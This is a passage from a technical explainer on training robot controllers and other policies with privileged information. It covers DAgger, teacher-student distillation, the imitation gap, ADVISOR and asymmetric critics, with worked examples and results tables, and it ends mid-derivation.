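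Because the teacher receives the hidden state as an input, it only has to learn how to respond to it. The student then gets a target for every joint at every step, which is far more informative than a reward. Its training is also steadier, because the target for a given state stays the same while the student improves. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on what the policy does next, which keeps changing. The second stage can also be much shorter. For RMA, a walking controller by Kumar and colleagues, the first stage took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about 24 hours on a desktop computer, and the second took 80 million steps and three hours.

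### Correcting the student's own mistakes

The easiest way to run the second stage is to record the teacher walking and train the student on the recordings, a method called *behaviour cloning*. But a good teacher rarely stumbles, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After one error, the student may be in a state unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make another.

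*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result on how bad this can get. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits. Then the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

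For example, let $\epsilon$ be 0.0001 and $T$ be 1,000, which is ten seconds of control at 100 steps per second. The student makes a first mistake in about one episode in ten, halfway through on average. If it never recovers, it gets the remaining 500 or so steps wrong, which averages to about 50 bad steps per episode across all episodes. If each mistake affected only one step, the average would be 0.1.

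Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the student control the robot while the teacher labels the results:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student, and record what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the student, and return to step 2.

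The excess cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the disagreement on the student's own states. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within five steps, $u$ is at most about 5, and the bound in the example is 0.5. But if one wrong step can send the robot off a ledge, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The bound also doesn't ensure that $\epsilon$ is small, and it may not be when the student lacks the teacher's information.

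DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in any state, including unusual ones. This is hard for a person, but a simulated teacher can label millions of states because the simulator has the hidden state for each. The student's own attempts aren't always enough, so *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) chooses at random whether the teacher or the student controls each training episode. The teacher's episodes reach later parts of the task that a beginner would never get to, and the student's episodes cover more of the other states.

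### Learning by Cheating

Chen and colleagues worked in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. Their teacher took a bird's-eye map showing lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and predicted points for the car to steer towards. It learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot that used the simulator's internal state. The student had a single forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

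The map made it easy to create examples of recovery. Chen and colleagues shifted and rotated it slightly, so the teacher practised getting back into its lane from positions the autopilot never reached. They also had the teacher predict a route for each of the four possible commands in every state and trained the student on all four routes, whereas a recorded drive shows only the one the autopilot took.

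They tested these ingredients separately on navigation routes, in a town and weather that weren't in the training data.

| What the student imitates | Routes for all four commands | Student drives during training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | No | No | 20% |
| Teacher | No | No | 16% |
| Teacher | No | Yes | 64% |
| Teacher | Yes | No | 96% |
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The gains came from using the privileged teacher to label new states and commands. Putting the teacher between the autopilot and the student didn't help by itself. The jump from 20% to 100% overstates the benefit, because the student that copied the autopilot had no examples of recovery. CILRS, an earlier system that imitated an expert directly but added noise to the training drives, scored 92% on the same test.

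Separating seeing from acting also helps diagnose failures. On a harder benchmark, in a later version of the simulator, the student completed 100% of routes on empty streets in familiar weather but only 70% in new weather. The teacher, whose map doesn't show the weather, completed 100% in both, so the student's failures in new weather came from its vision. In dense traffic, even the teacher completed only about 45% of routes, so better vision alone wouldn't have been enough to drive well there.

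### Walking over rough terrain

Lee and colleagues adapted this method to a four-legged robot called ANYmal and replaced the autopilot with a reward for moving in the commanded direction. Besides friction and contact forces, the teacher's privileged inputs included the ground height at nine points around each foot and any pushes that the simulator applied. One part of the teacher's network compressed these inputs into a vector $\bar{l}_t$, and another combined that vector with the sensor readings to produce an action $\bar{a}_t$. The student had to reproduce both from its history $H$, by minimizing

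$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl(\bar{a}_t(o_t, x_t) - a_t(o_t, H)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\bar{l}_t(o_t, x_t) - l_t(H)\bigr)^2.$$

The second term trains the student to extract the information behind the action as well as to learn the action. Lee and colleagues used DAgger to generate the training states. They also adjusted the simulated terrain throughout training to keep it difficult but passable.

Their test of privileged training is unusually clean. They trained the same student network, with a memory of 20 sensor readings, both with the two-stage method and directly by reinforcement learning. They ran each version five times with different random seeds. The directly trained network didn't learn to balance, and it couldn't walk on a slope or cross a step. Its reward never came close to that of the teacher or of the identical network that had copied the teacher.

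Since the two students had the same sensors and architecture, the difference must come from training. But the direct runs used settings from the teacher's training, which may not have suited a different kind of network, and Lee and colleagues claim only that these runs failed within a reasonable time. The MNIST advantage in the previous section vanished with longer training, so some caution is appropriate here. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher makes learning much faster, and weaker evidence that the student could never have learned alone. (Another option is to give the privileged information only to the critic. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) calls this effective, but warns that a large difference in observations can still make complex behaviour hard to learn from reward alone.)

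Further tests support the idea that the student learned to sense the terrain through its joints. When the researchers pushed the simulated robot sideways for five seconds, a controller with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than one that had only a single reading. Longer memory also helped the hind legs clear a step that the front legs had already encountered. After training the student, the researchers fitted a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal activity. When a front foot hit a step, the reconstruction showed higher ground ahead, with more uncertainty.

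The real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water, although the simulator had only rigid ground. It also completed four 60-minute missions without a failure in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition. But the controller learns about the ground by touching it, so it can't anticipate a drop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to.

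### Estimating only what matters

In RMA, Kumar and colleagues gave the student the teacher's action network and replaced only the part that needed privileged information, so the student didn't have to learn to walk. In the first stage, an encoder $\mu$ compressed 17 hidden quantities $e_t$ into eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$. The hidden quantities were the payload's mass and position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and local terrain height. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the action network together, so the eight numbers only had to capture what was useful for walking.

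In the second stage, an *adaptation module* $\phi$ learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions by minimizing $\|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|^2$. Its training data came from the robot walking with the module's own estimates, which were random at first. Collecting data this way has the same purpose as DAgger, because data from a robot using the true values would contain only smooth walking.

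Compression makes the estimation problem easier. A heavy payload and weak motors might both make the legs lag behind their commands, and half a second of movement may not be enough to tell them apart. If the right response is the same, the policy doesn't need to distinguish them. In simulated tests with wider ranges of conditions than in training, the controllers had these success rates:

| Controller | Success rate |
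|---|---|
| Policy with the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA, which estimates the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Policy trained without hidden quantities or an estimate | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the original hidden quantities | 56.5% |

RMA recovered about 80% of the advantage of having the true values, so most of what the policy needed could be inferred from recent movement. Policies that estimated the original quantities did worse than policies with no estimate. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained one network to reconstruct the bird's-eye map from the camera and another to drive from the reconstruction. Success in the test town was between 30% and 65%, depending on the weather and training data, compared with 100% for the student that learned the teacher's decisions. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had rejected the same approach for classifiers.

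The policy in the third row also lacked the half-second history, so the 11-point gain over it isn't purely an effect of privileged training. Kumar and colleagues say that a policy trained directly on the history walked unnaturally and performed poorly, but they don't give figures.

On the physical robot, the module's output changed when the feet began to slip on an oily plastic sheet, and it stayed changed after the robot regained its rhythm. With RMA, the robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. It walked down some stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not trained on stairs.

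### Changes to the second stage

More recent systems keep the privileged teacher but often combine copying with reinforcement learning, so the student can learn to depart from the teacher when the teacher's action doesn't suit a robot with less information. In *PAINT* (2026), a legged robot helps a partner carry an object. The teacher's inputs include the forces between the robot and its partner, but the student has to infer the partner's intentions from sensing its own body. The student maximizes its expected return minus a penalty, $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, for differing from the teacher. *SOLO* also reduces the reward when an action leads to a state where the student and teacher disagree, so the student learns to avoid situations where it copies badly.

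In *Walk the PLANC* (2026), a humanoid student first copies a privileged teacher that can stand and walk on easy ground, then continues by reinforcement learning with noisy sensors and no teacher. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, the teacher and student train together and share one action network. Copying can also combine several specialists into one student. *APEX* (2026) uses DAgger-style training to merge humanoid teachers for skills such as climbing, walking and crawling, and *STRIDER* (2026) merges a walking expert and a stepping expert using both DAgger and reinforcement learning.

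Stepping stones are a demanding test because a robot can fall if it misplaces a foot by a few centimetres. Crismariu and Cosner (*MARCH*, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to cross them. A planner with access to the true terrain chose footholds four steps ahead and generated a reference motion. The teacher received this motion as an input and was rewarded for following it. The student received a depth image of 32 by 24 pixels and a short history of body readings.

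When two stones are side by side, a student that averages its teacher's actions might step between them. Crismariu and Cosner therefore had the student output two possible distributions of actions, with a probability for each, and follow the more probable one. The student succeeded in 66.7% of 1,024 simulated trials on a randomized path of four stones. On the real robot, the researchers kept adjusting the system until it made one successful crossing, and they claim no success rate. They say the physical robot was much less repeatable than the simulation, and attribute this to the camera's delay and limited accuracy.

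*MARCH* tests the value of the reference motion, not of a privileged teacher, because the main comparison system also had a privileged teacher. With the reference motion, the teacher needed 10,000 training episodes instead of 20,000, and the student moved more smoothly, though both systems travelled similar distances and took about the same time to train.

### A teacher with the rest of the recording

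Privileged information can come from recordings as well as simulators. In a recording of a robot inserting a plug, the later frames show where the plug went, which the robot couldn't observe when it chose its movement. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives these frames to a teacher. In the paper's simulated LIBERO tasks, the student gets only the current image from each camera, while the teacher also gets eight images from the next 32 action steps.

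The teacher and student share most of one network. Each condenses its images into 32 vectors, and a shared action predictor uses those vectors, the robot's joint positions and the instruction to generate a short sequence of movements. The teacher learns from the recorded actions. The student learns from those actions half the time and from the teacher's predictions the other half, and it also learns to match the teacher's 32 vectors. The student can learn which details of the present image usually matter for what comes next, even though it can't predict everything in the later frames.

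He et al. removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version on LIBERO, with 2,000 trials, and on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks.

| Training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 97.05% | 53.48% |
| Shared network, no copying | 97.35% | 62.83% |
| Student copies actions | 97.50% | 63.10% |
| Student copies the 32 vectors | 97.10% | 59.08% |
| Student copies both | 98.50% | 63.71% |

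The full method cut failures on LIBERO from 59 to 30, and most of that gain required copying the teacher. But on LIBERO-Plus, sharing a network with the teacher accounted for over nine of the ten points gained. Some of this may have little to do with the later frames, because the shared network is trained to predict actions twice on every example instead of once. Adding a second branch that sees only the current images would help separate the effect of the later frames from that of the extra training.

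The researchers also tried six tasks on a physical two-armed robot, including pouring water and inserting a plug, with 20 trials of each. The full method succeeded in 45 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for Fast-WAM, the existing system it builds on. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Fast-WAM also processes images differently, so the test doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution.

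## When does copying a better-informed teacher fail?

The walking robots could work out most of what their teachers knew from their own recent movement. Copying works much less well when the student has to do something extra to get the missing information. Suppose a prize worth 1 point is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and opening a door ends the game. A player can look behind the doors first, but loses 0.1 points for doing so. The teacher already sees the prize, so it never looks. It opens the correct door immediately and earns 1 point.

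A student that copies this teacher sees the same input at the start of every game, but the teacher opens the left door in half the games and the right door in the other half. The student learns to open each door half the time, which earns 0.5 on average. It could have earned 0.9 by looking first.

Neither more data nor DAgger, in which the teacher labels states that the student reaches by itself, would help. If the student ever looked, the teacher's next label would be useful, since both would then see the prize. But the teacher's label at the start is always "open left" or "open right", so the student learns not to look. This failure occurs even though the teacher makes no mistakes and the student copies it as well as it can.

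### Why the student learns an average

Let $H$ be the student's history, $U$ the privileged information, and $q_U(a \mid H)$ the teacher's probability of taking action $a$. The *averaged teacher* is what remains after averaging over everything $U$ could be, given the student's history:

$$\bar q(a \mid H) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q_U(a \mid H) \,\big|\, H\bigr].$$

With the doors, the averaged teacher opens left half the time, opens right half the time and never looks.

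Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, a paper on language models, split the forward KL divergence (the version with the teacher first) into two parts. For any student policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_U \,\|\, \pi)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_U \,\|\, \bar q)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, \pi)\bigr].$$

To prove this, we split $\ln(q_U/\pi)$ into $\ln(q_U/\bar q) + \ln(\bar q/\pi)$ and average each term over the teacher's actions. The second term doesn't depend on $U$, so averaging it over actions drawn from $\bar q$ gives the same result.

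The first part doesn't contain $\pi$, so training can't reduce it. The second part is zero if the student equals the averaged teacher and positive otherwise. The best student under forward KL is therefore the averaged teacher, and training pushes a network that can't represent it exactly toward the closest approximation it can represent. With squared error, which Lee and colleagues used for their walking robot, the same reasoning shows that the best student outputs the teacher's average action.

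The part that no student can remove equals the *conditional mutual information* $I(A;U \mid H)$, where $A$ is the teacher's action. This measures how much $U$ helps predict the teacher's action once $H$ is known. It is zero if the teacher would behave the same way whatever $U$ was. In the door example, $H$ alone leaves two equally likely actions and adding $U$ determines which one the teacher takes, so the value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

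The student that opens a door at random has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. Suppose another student looks 90% of the time and then opens the correct door, and opens a door at random the other 10% of the time. It earns 0.86 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first student. But its loss is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, of which 2.3 is removable, so further training would push it back towards opening doors at random. A student that always looked would have an infinite loss.

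The size of the irremovable part doesn't indicate how much reward the student loses. If both doors had a prize, and the teacher chose between them with a coin flip that the student couldn't see, the mutual information would still be 0.69, but the student would lose no reward by copying.

At the other extreme, a perfect teacher may teach the student nothing. Feng and colleagues give the example of writing a string of bits that must all be the same. A student could always succeed by repeating its first bit, but with ten bits, one that picks each bit at random succeeds on average only once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and writes the attempt's last bit in every position, so it always succeeds. But that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it. Averaged over the student's possible attempts, the teacher's choice at each position is therefore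 also a coin flip, so copying it doesn't change the student.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the same averaging result and named the problem the *imitation gap*, meaning the mismatch between the teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by imitating it. The gap matters when it reduces the student's reward.

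One of their test problems, Poisoned Doors, has four doors. The first is worth 1 but needs a ten-digit code, which is the same in every game. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and their order changes from game to game. The teacher knows the order and opens the door worth 2. The student doesn't know the order, so if it copies the teacher perfectly, it opens one of those three at random, for an average of $(2 - 2 - 2)/3 \approx -0.67$. The best it could do is enter the code and earn 1.

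In the experiment, imitation scored −0.59 and reinforcement learning scored 0. A student scores 0 by going to the first door and entering the wrong code. The code has ten digits with three possible values each, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and training lasted about 300,000 steps, enough for roughly 27,000 attempts. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning in the usual ways scored −0.17. Starting with imitation can make things worse here, because the student first has to unlearn opening the poisoned doors.

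A teacher doesn't need to know everything for a gap to appear. Weihs and colleagues also tested students on a grid with a goal in one corner, and varied how far the student and teacher could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, and much worse when it could see slightly further. (The widest gaps weren't always the worst, however.)

A one-dimensional version shows why. The student starts in the middle of a corridor, ten cells from each end, and can see one cell ahead. The goal is at one end, so the student should walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher can see the goal from the start, and goes left in half the games and right in the other half. A student that copies the teacher's average behavior therefore moves left or right at random until it sees an end. This takes 81 steps on average, compared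 with nine if it walks straight.

### What the student needs to be able to infer

Copying can lose reward even when the student has no way to get more information. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* proves this for a problem with only one decision, two states, two observations and two actions. Even with unlimited data, the copying student falls short of the best possible student by at least

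$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how well the observations distinguish the states, from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ can be any number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a patient is equally likely to have a mild or a serious disease, and the student can't tell which. One drug gives a reward of 0.1 against the mild disease, another gives a reward of 1 against the serious one, and each is useless against the other disease. The teacher knows the diagnosis, so it prescribes each drug half the time. A student that copies those proportions gets an average reward of 0.275, but always prescribing the second drug would give 0.5. Copying does worse because the teacher's average choices reflect how often each drug is right, but not how much it helps. The loss of 0.225 matches the formula with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma$ close to 0.

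The paper then gives a condition under which copying works, the *deterministic filter condition*. It has two requirements:

- The first observation determines the first state.
- After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state, $s_t = \psi_t(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.

A student that has learned the functions $\psi_t$ can track the state through the whole episode and do what the teacher would do, even when individual observations are almost useless. For example, in a hotel where all the rooms look identical, a robot that always starts in the same room and moves exactly one room at a time can tell where it is by counting its moves. The condition also covers environments where every observation belongs to only one state, or where the last $k$ observations and actions determine the state, even if $k$ is unknown. The two-door game fails the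 first requirement because the player's first observation gives no clue about the prize.

When the condition holds, privileged information provably helps. The algorithm uses the simulator to record which state follows each combination of state, action and observation, and learns $\psi_t$ from these records. The number of episodes and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without access to the state, the number of samples can grow exponentially with $k$ in the worst case. With four actions and $k = 10$, the exponential factor is about a million.

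Real robots rarely meet such a strict condition, so Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure how far a problem is from meeting it. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the student's history, the *decodability error* at step $t$ is

$$\varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\bigr],$$

which is the chance that the student's best guess at the state is wrong. For the earlier robot that slips on 60% of steps on ice and 10% on concrete, the error is 0.5 before it moves. After one step it should guess ice if it slipped and concrete if it didn't, and this guess is wrong 25% of the time.

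Song and colleagues use this error to limit how far the student can fall behind the teacher. Their student $\pi_S$ forms an estimate $\tilde b_t$ of the belief, draws a state from it, and takes the action the teacher would take in that state. With exact beliefs $b_t$, this is the averaged teacher again, here called $\pi_B$. If the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t(\pi_B) \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}\bigl[\|b_t - \tilde b_t\|_1\bigr].$$

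The left side is the teacher's expected return minus the student's. The first sum on the right accounts for the return lost because the history doesn't fully identify the state, even if the student uses it perfectly. It has a factor of 2 because the student can go wrong only if the true state or the state it drew differs from the most likely one, and each happens with probability $\varepsilon_t$. The second sum accounts for the return lost because the student's beliefs are inaccurate, for example because it remembers only the last three camera images. The term $\|b_t - \tilde b_t\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the exact and estimated probabilities. Both sums run over the whole episode because a mistake at any step could spoil the rest.

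A small bound guarantees that copying will work, but a large one doesn't prove that it will fail. In the doors example, the error at the start is 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 1, while the actual loss is 0.5. The bound also compares the student with the teacher, whose performance may be impossible for the student to match. Even the best possible student earns 0.1 less than the teacher in this example, so only 0.4 of the copying student's loss is avoidable.

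### Why randomness matters

Song and colleagues study when the decodability error is small, using a model in which each observation identifies the state, except that with probability $\delta$ it may be misleading. If the environment is otherwise deterministic, later observations correct earlier misleading ones, so the first sum in the bound stays roughly proportional to $\delta$ however long the episode is. If the environment is random, each step can create new uncertainty that past observations don't resolve.

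In Song and colleagues' extreme case, the state changes by a fair coin flip at every step. The student earns reward for naming the state, but its sensor is wrong with probability $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the student has at most a 0.003% chance of matching the teacher for 100 steps in a row. They call this kind of error irreducible, and their proof covers matching the teacher's whole sequence of actions. The loss of reward is much smaller. A student that always trusts the sensor is right 90% of the time, and one that copies the averaged teacher is right 82%.

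Reinforcement learning without a teacher instead needs older observations to add little to what the recent ones show. In the same model, if $\delta$ is below 1/8, the bound on the error from forgetting older observations is multiplied by $\sqrt{8\delta}$ for each extra observation the student remembers, or about 0.28 when $\delta = 0.01$. This bound holds whether or not the environment is random. So in theory, reinforcement learning can improve with a longer memory and more computation, while copying may reach a limit.

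Song and colleagues then compared the two methods on three simulated tasks: walker-run, which uses a simple two-legged body, and dog-walk and humanoid-walk, which are harder. The teacher received the simulator's full state, while the student normally received the last three camera images. It is easy to predict joint angles from these images but hard to predict how fast the limbs rotate.

Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks. It also learned faster than reinforcement learning on images, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning, which trains on recordings of the teacher, was competitive on walker-run but worse on the other two.

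The researchers then added random noise to every motor command in humanoid-walk and dog-walk, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels. A longer memory took more computing time and sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but it didn't help DAgger. This fits the theory, because without noise a limb's speed depends on its earlier position and the forces on it, while noise changes the speed in a way that can't be inferred from earlier images.

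The theory explains only some of these results. Song and colleagues trained networks to estimate how much information older images add to recent ones, and expected reinforcement learning to do worst where older images add most. By this estimate dog-walk was the hardest of the three tasks, but reinforcement learning came closer to the best result there than on the other two. Adding motor noise barely changed the estimate. The finding that noise favours reinforcement learning is therefore better supported than the explanation for it, though the finding comes from artificial noise on two tasks.

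These tasks also don't require the student to seek out information. Song and colleagues cite the "Tiger Door", a classic 1995 problem much like the two doors, as an example of a more fundamental failure. They leave such problems to future work.

### Why a teacher trained with noise can be easier to copy

The student only has to predict the teacher's action, although the bound above assumes that it has to identify the state. Song and colleagues prove a version with *action-prediction error*, the chance that the student's best guess at the teacher's action is wrong. If two states look the same to the student and the teacher does the same thing in both, confusing them does not add to this error. The walking controller RMA relies on the same fact when it compresses its hidden quantities.

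This suggests choosing a teacher whose actions vary less between similar states. Song and colleagues trained teachers with motor noise of 0.1 to 0.5 and had students copy each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Students of some noisier teachers earned more reward than students of the teacher trained at 0.2, even though that teacher's noise matched their environment. The gain was substantial on humanoid-walk and slight on dog-walk. The noisier teachers that produced these gains also had actions that were easier to predict.

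A foothold illustrates one possible reason. Suppose a foot can land anywhere on a stone 20 centimetres wide. If the teacher has perfect control, every spot works equally well, so it might aim for the left edge from one posture and the right edge from a very similar one. If noise can move the foot by up to 8 centimetres either way, only the middle 4 centimetres are safe to aim for, so the teacher's choices become much more alike. If noise can move it more than 10 centimetres, no spot is safe, and the best choice might again vary a lot between postures.

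The advantage disappeared when the students' environment had no motor noise, where the best teacher to copy was the one trained without noise. Song and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say their explanation doesn't guarantee an improvement in general. The method also can't solve the two-door game, because the two cases have opposite correct doors and no amount of smoothing gives the teacher one action that suits both.

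### Switching between imitation and reward

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, leaves the teacher alone and changes what the student learns from it. In each state $s$, the student minimizes a weighted combination of an imitation loss and a reinforcement-learning loss:

$$w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \bigl(1 - w(s)\bigr)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(s), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}.$$

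To set the weight, ADVISOR also trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, so this policy approaches the averaged teacher. The distance $d(s)$ is the KL divergence from the teacher to the auxiliary policy. A large distance means the student can't reproduce the teacher's choice, so the reward should guide it instead. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

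At the start of the two-door game, the distance is $\ln 2$, so with $\alpha = 4$, the lowest value the researchers tried in their small test problems, the imitation weight is only 1/16. After looking, the student can reproduce the teacher's choice exactly, so the weight is 1. The student therefore learns from the reward that looking first is worthwhile, and then learns from the teacher to open the door with the prize.

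On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible without knowing which door is worth 2. The student learns from the reward to avoid the poisoned doors, and can learn the digits from the teacher once it is at the first door. In another test, the student had to cross a dark grid with rivers of lava, and could turn on a light. The teacher didn't need the light and never turned it on. ADVISOR scored 0.8 out of 1, and every other kind of method scored 0.

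Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to have an imitation gap, so standard benchmarks are a fairer test. The researchers used two, both navigation tasks in realistic simulated buildings, with a teacher that follows the shortest path on a full map. The student knows the coordinates of its goal in the first task and has to find an object, such as a baseball bat, in the second. The figures are success rates.

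| Training | Reach a point | Find an object, after 10% of training | Find an object, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mix of both | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

Imitation does nearly as well as reinforcement learning when the student knows where to go, but less than half as well when the student has to search for an object. A teacher that walks straight to the object never demonstrates searching. ADVISOR is clearly the best method when the student knows where to go. When the student has to search, ADVISOR learns faster, but reinforcement learning ends with a slightly higher success rate.

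ADVISOR can give imitation too much weight because the weight depends only on whether the student can copy the teacher in the current state. Suppose the teacher always enters a maze by the same gate and then follows a route that the student can't see. The student can easily copy the first step, so ADVISOR gives imitation a high weight at the gate, even though the student would do better to stay out.

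### Changing the teacher

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, deal with this kind of maze by training the teacher and student together. The teacher maximizes its reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from the student:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s))\bigr].$$

The penalty reduces the teacher's reward, so the teacher learns to avoid situations where the student will later disagree with it. The penalty also adjusts the teacher's actions directly during training, making them more like the student's. A third network predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs, which avoids simulating a camera image at every step.

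In the door example, a teacher that opens the correct door immediately earns at most $1 - 0.69\lambda$, because the student can't do better than guess. If the student has learned to look first, a teacher that also looks earns 0.9 with no penalty, so looking is better for the teacher when $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. But if the student never looks, the teacher incurs a large penalty for looking, so the teacher and student could also settle on opening doors immediately. The outcome may depend on what they try early in training.

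In Messikommer and colleagues' maze, the teacher can tell the safe path from lava, but the student can't. A teacher trained without the penalty went through the maze, and its student failed. With the penalty, the teacher learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run.

Two other tasks used camera images. In one, a drone had to fly around pillars using a camera that captured only part of its surroundings, while the teacher was given the drone's distance from every pillar. In the other, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own view of the handle.

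| Training | Drone success | Drawer success |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| The new method without changing the teacher | 38% | 61% |
| The full method | 46% | 88% |

The teachers themselves succeeded more than 98% of the time with the drone and every time with the drawer. With the full method, the drone's teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the arm's teacher kept the handle visible.

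On the drone task, a version that left the teacher unchanged achieved most of the improvement over DAgger. In that version, the teacher and student already share the network's final layer, which the teacher trains on far more data than the student sees. Changing the teacher brought a further gain from 38% to 46%, which is small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The drawer task gives stronger evidence that changing the teacher helps, with a gain of 27 points over five runs. Tests on the drawer also suggest that adjusting the teacher's actions directly matters more than reducing its reward. Success fell to 74% without the reward penalty and to 47% without the direct adjustment, though the 47% figure varied widely between runs.

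Developers can use this method only if they can retrain the teacher, which rules out recorded human demonstrations. ADVISOR works with a fixed teacher, but the student has to discover by trial and error which actions are useful, such as looking. Both methods also depend on a reward that measures success at the task. If the student had only the teacher's actions to learn from, training would still favour the student that opens doors at random.

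## What if the extra information is used only to score actions?

In the two-door game, copying failed because the teacher never needed to look behind the doors. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the hidden state to the critic, which they discard after training, and letting the policy learn from reward. Researchers call this design the *asymmetric actor-critic* ("actor" is another word for the policy).

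### Where the critic enters

A policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training moves them in the direction that raises the expected return $J$. The *policy gradient* gives this direction. Leaving out discounting, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \bigl(G_t - V_t\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Bigr].$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction of it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely after history $h_t$. The difference $G_t - V_t$, called the *advantage*, sets the size and sign of the change.

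The critic appears only in $V_t$, and on average this term contributes nothing. To check this, we fix the history and the prediction and average over the policy's possible actions:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\, V_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = V_t\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The calculation requires $V_t$ to be the same whichever action the policy takes. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) show that it is sufficient for the critic's extra information to be independent of the current action, given the history. A friction coefficient meets this condition because the simulator set it before the robot moved. The final outcome of the attempt doesn't, and a critic that received it would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would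 never change.

### Less noise around the same average

Suppose one history is compatible with two equally likely states, and the return is 10 in one and 0 in the other. A critic without the state can do no better than predict 5, which is off by 5 every time, while a critic with the state correctly predicts 10 or 0.

Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Action A adds 0.5 to the return in either state, and action B subtracts 0.5.

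| State | Action | Return | Advantage, critic without the state | Advantage, critic with the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | B | 9.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Bad | A | 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | B | −0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

With either critic, A's advantage averages 0.5 and B's averages −0.5, so the average gradient is the same. But without the state, luck affects the estimated advantage far more than the choice of action does. When the policy chooses B in the good state, the algorithm makes B more likely, although A would have been better. Without the state, it takes about 400 tries of A to bring the typical error in its average advantage down to 0.25, half its true advantage, while one try is enough with the state.

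In general, if $z$ is the privileged information, the variance of the return splits into two parts:

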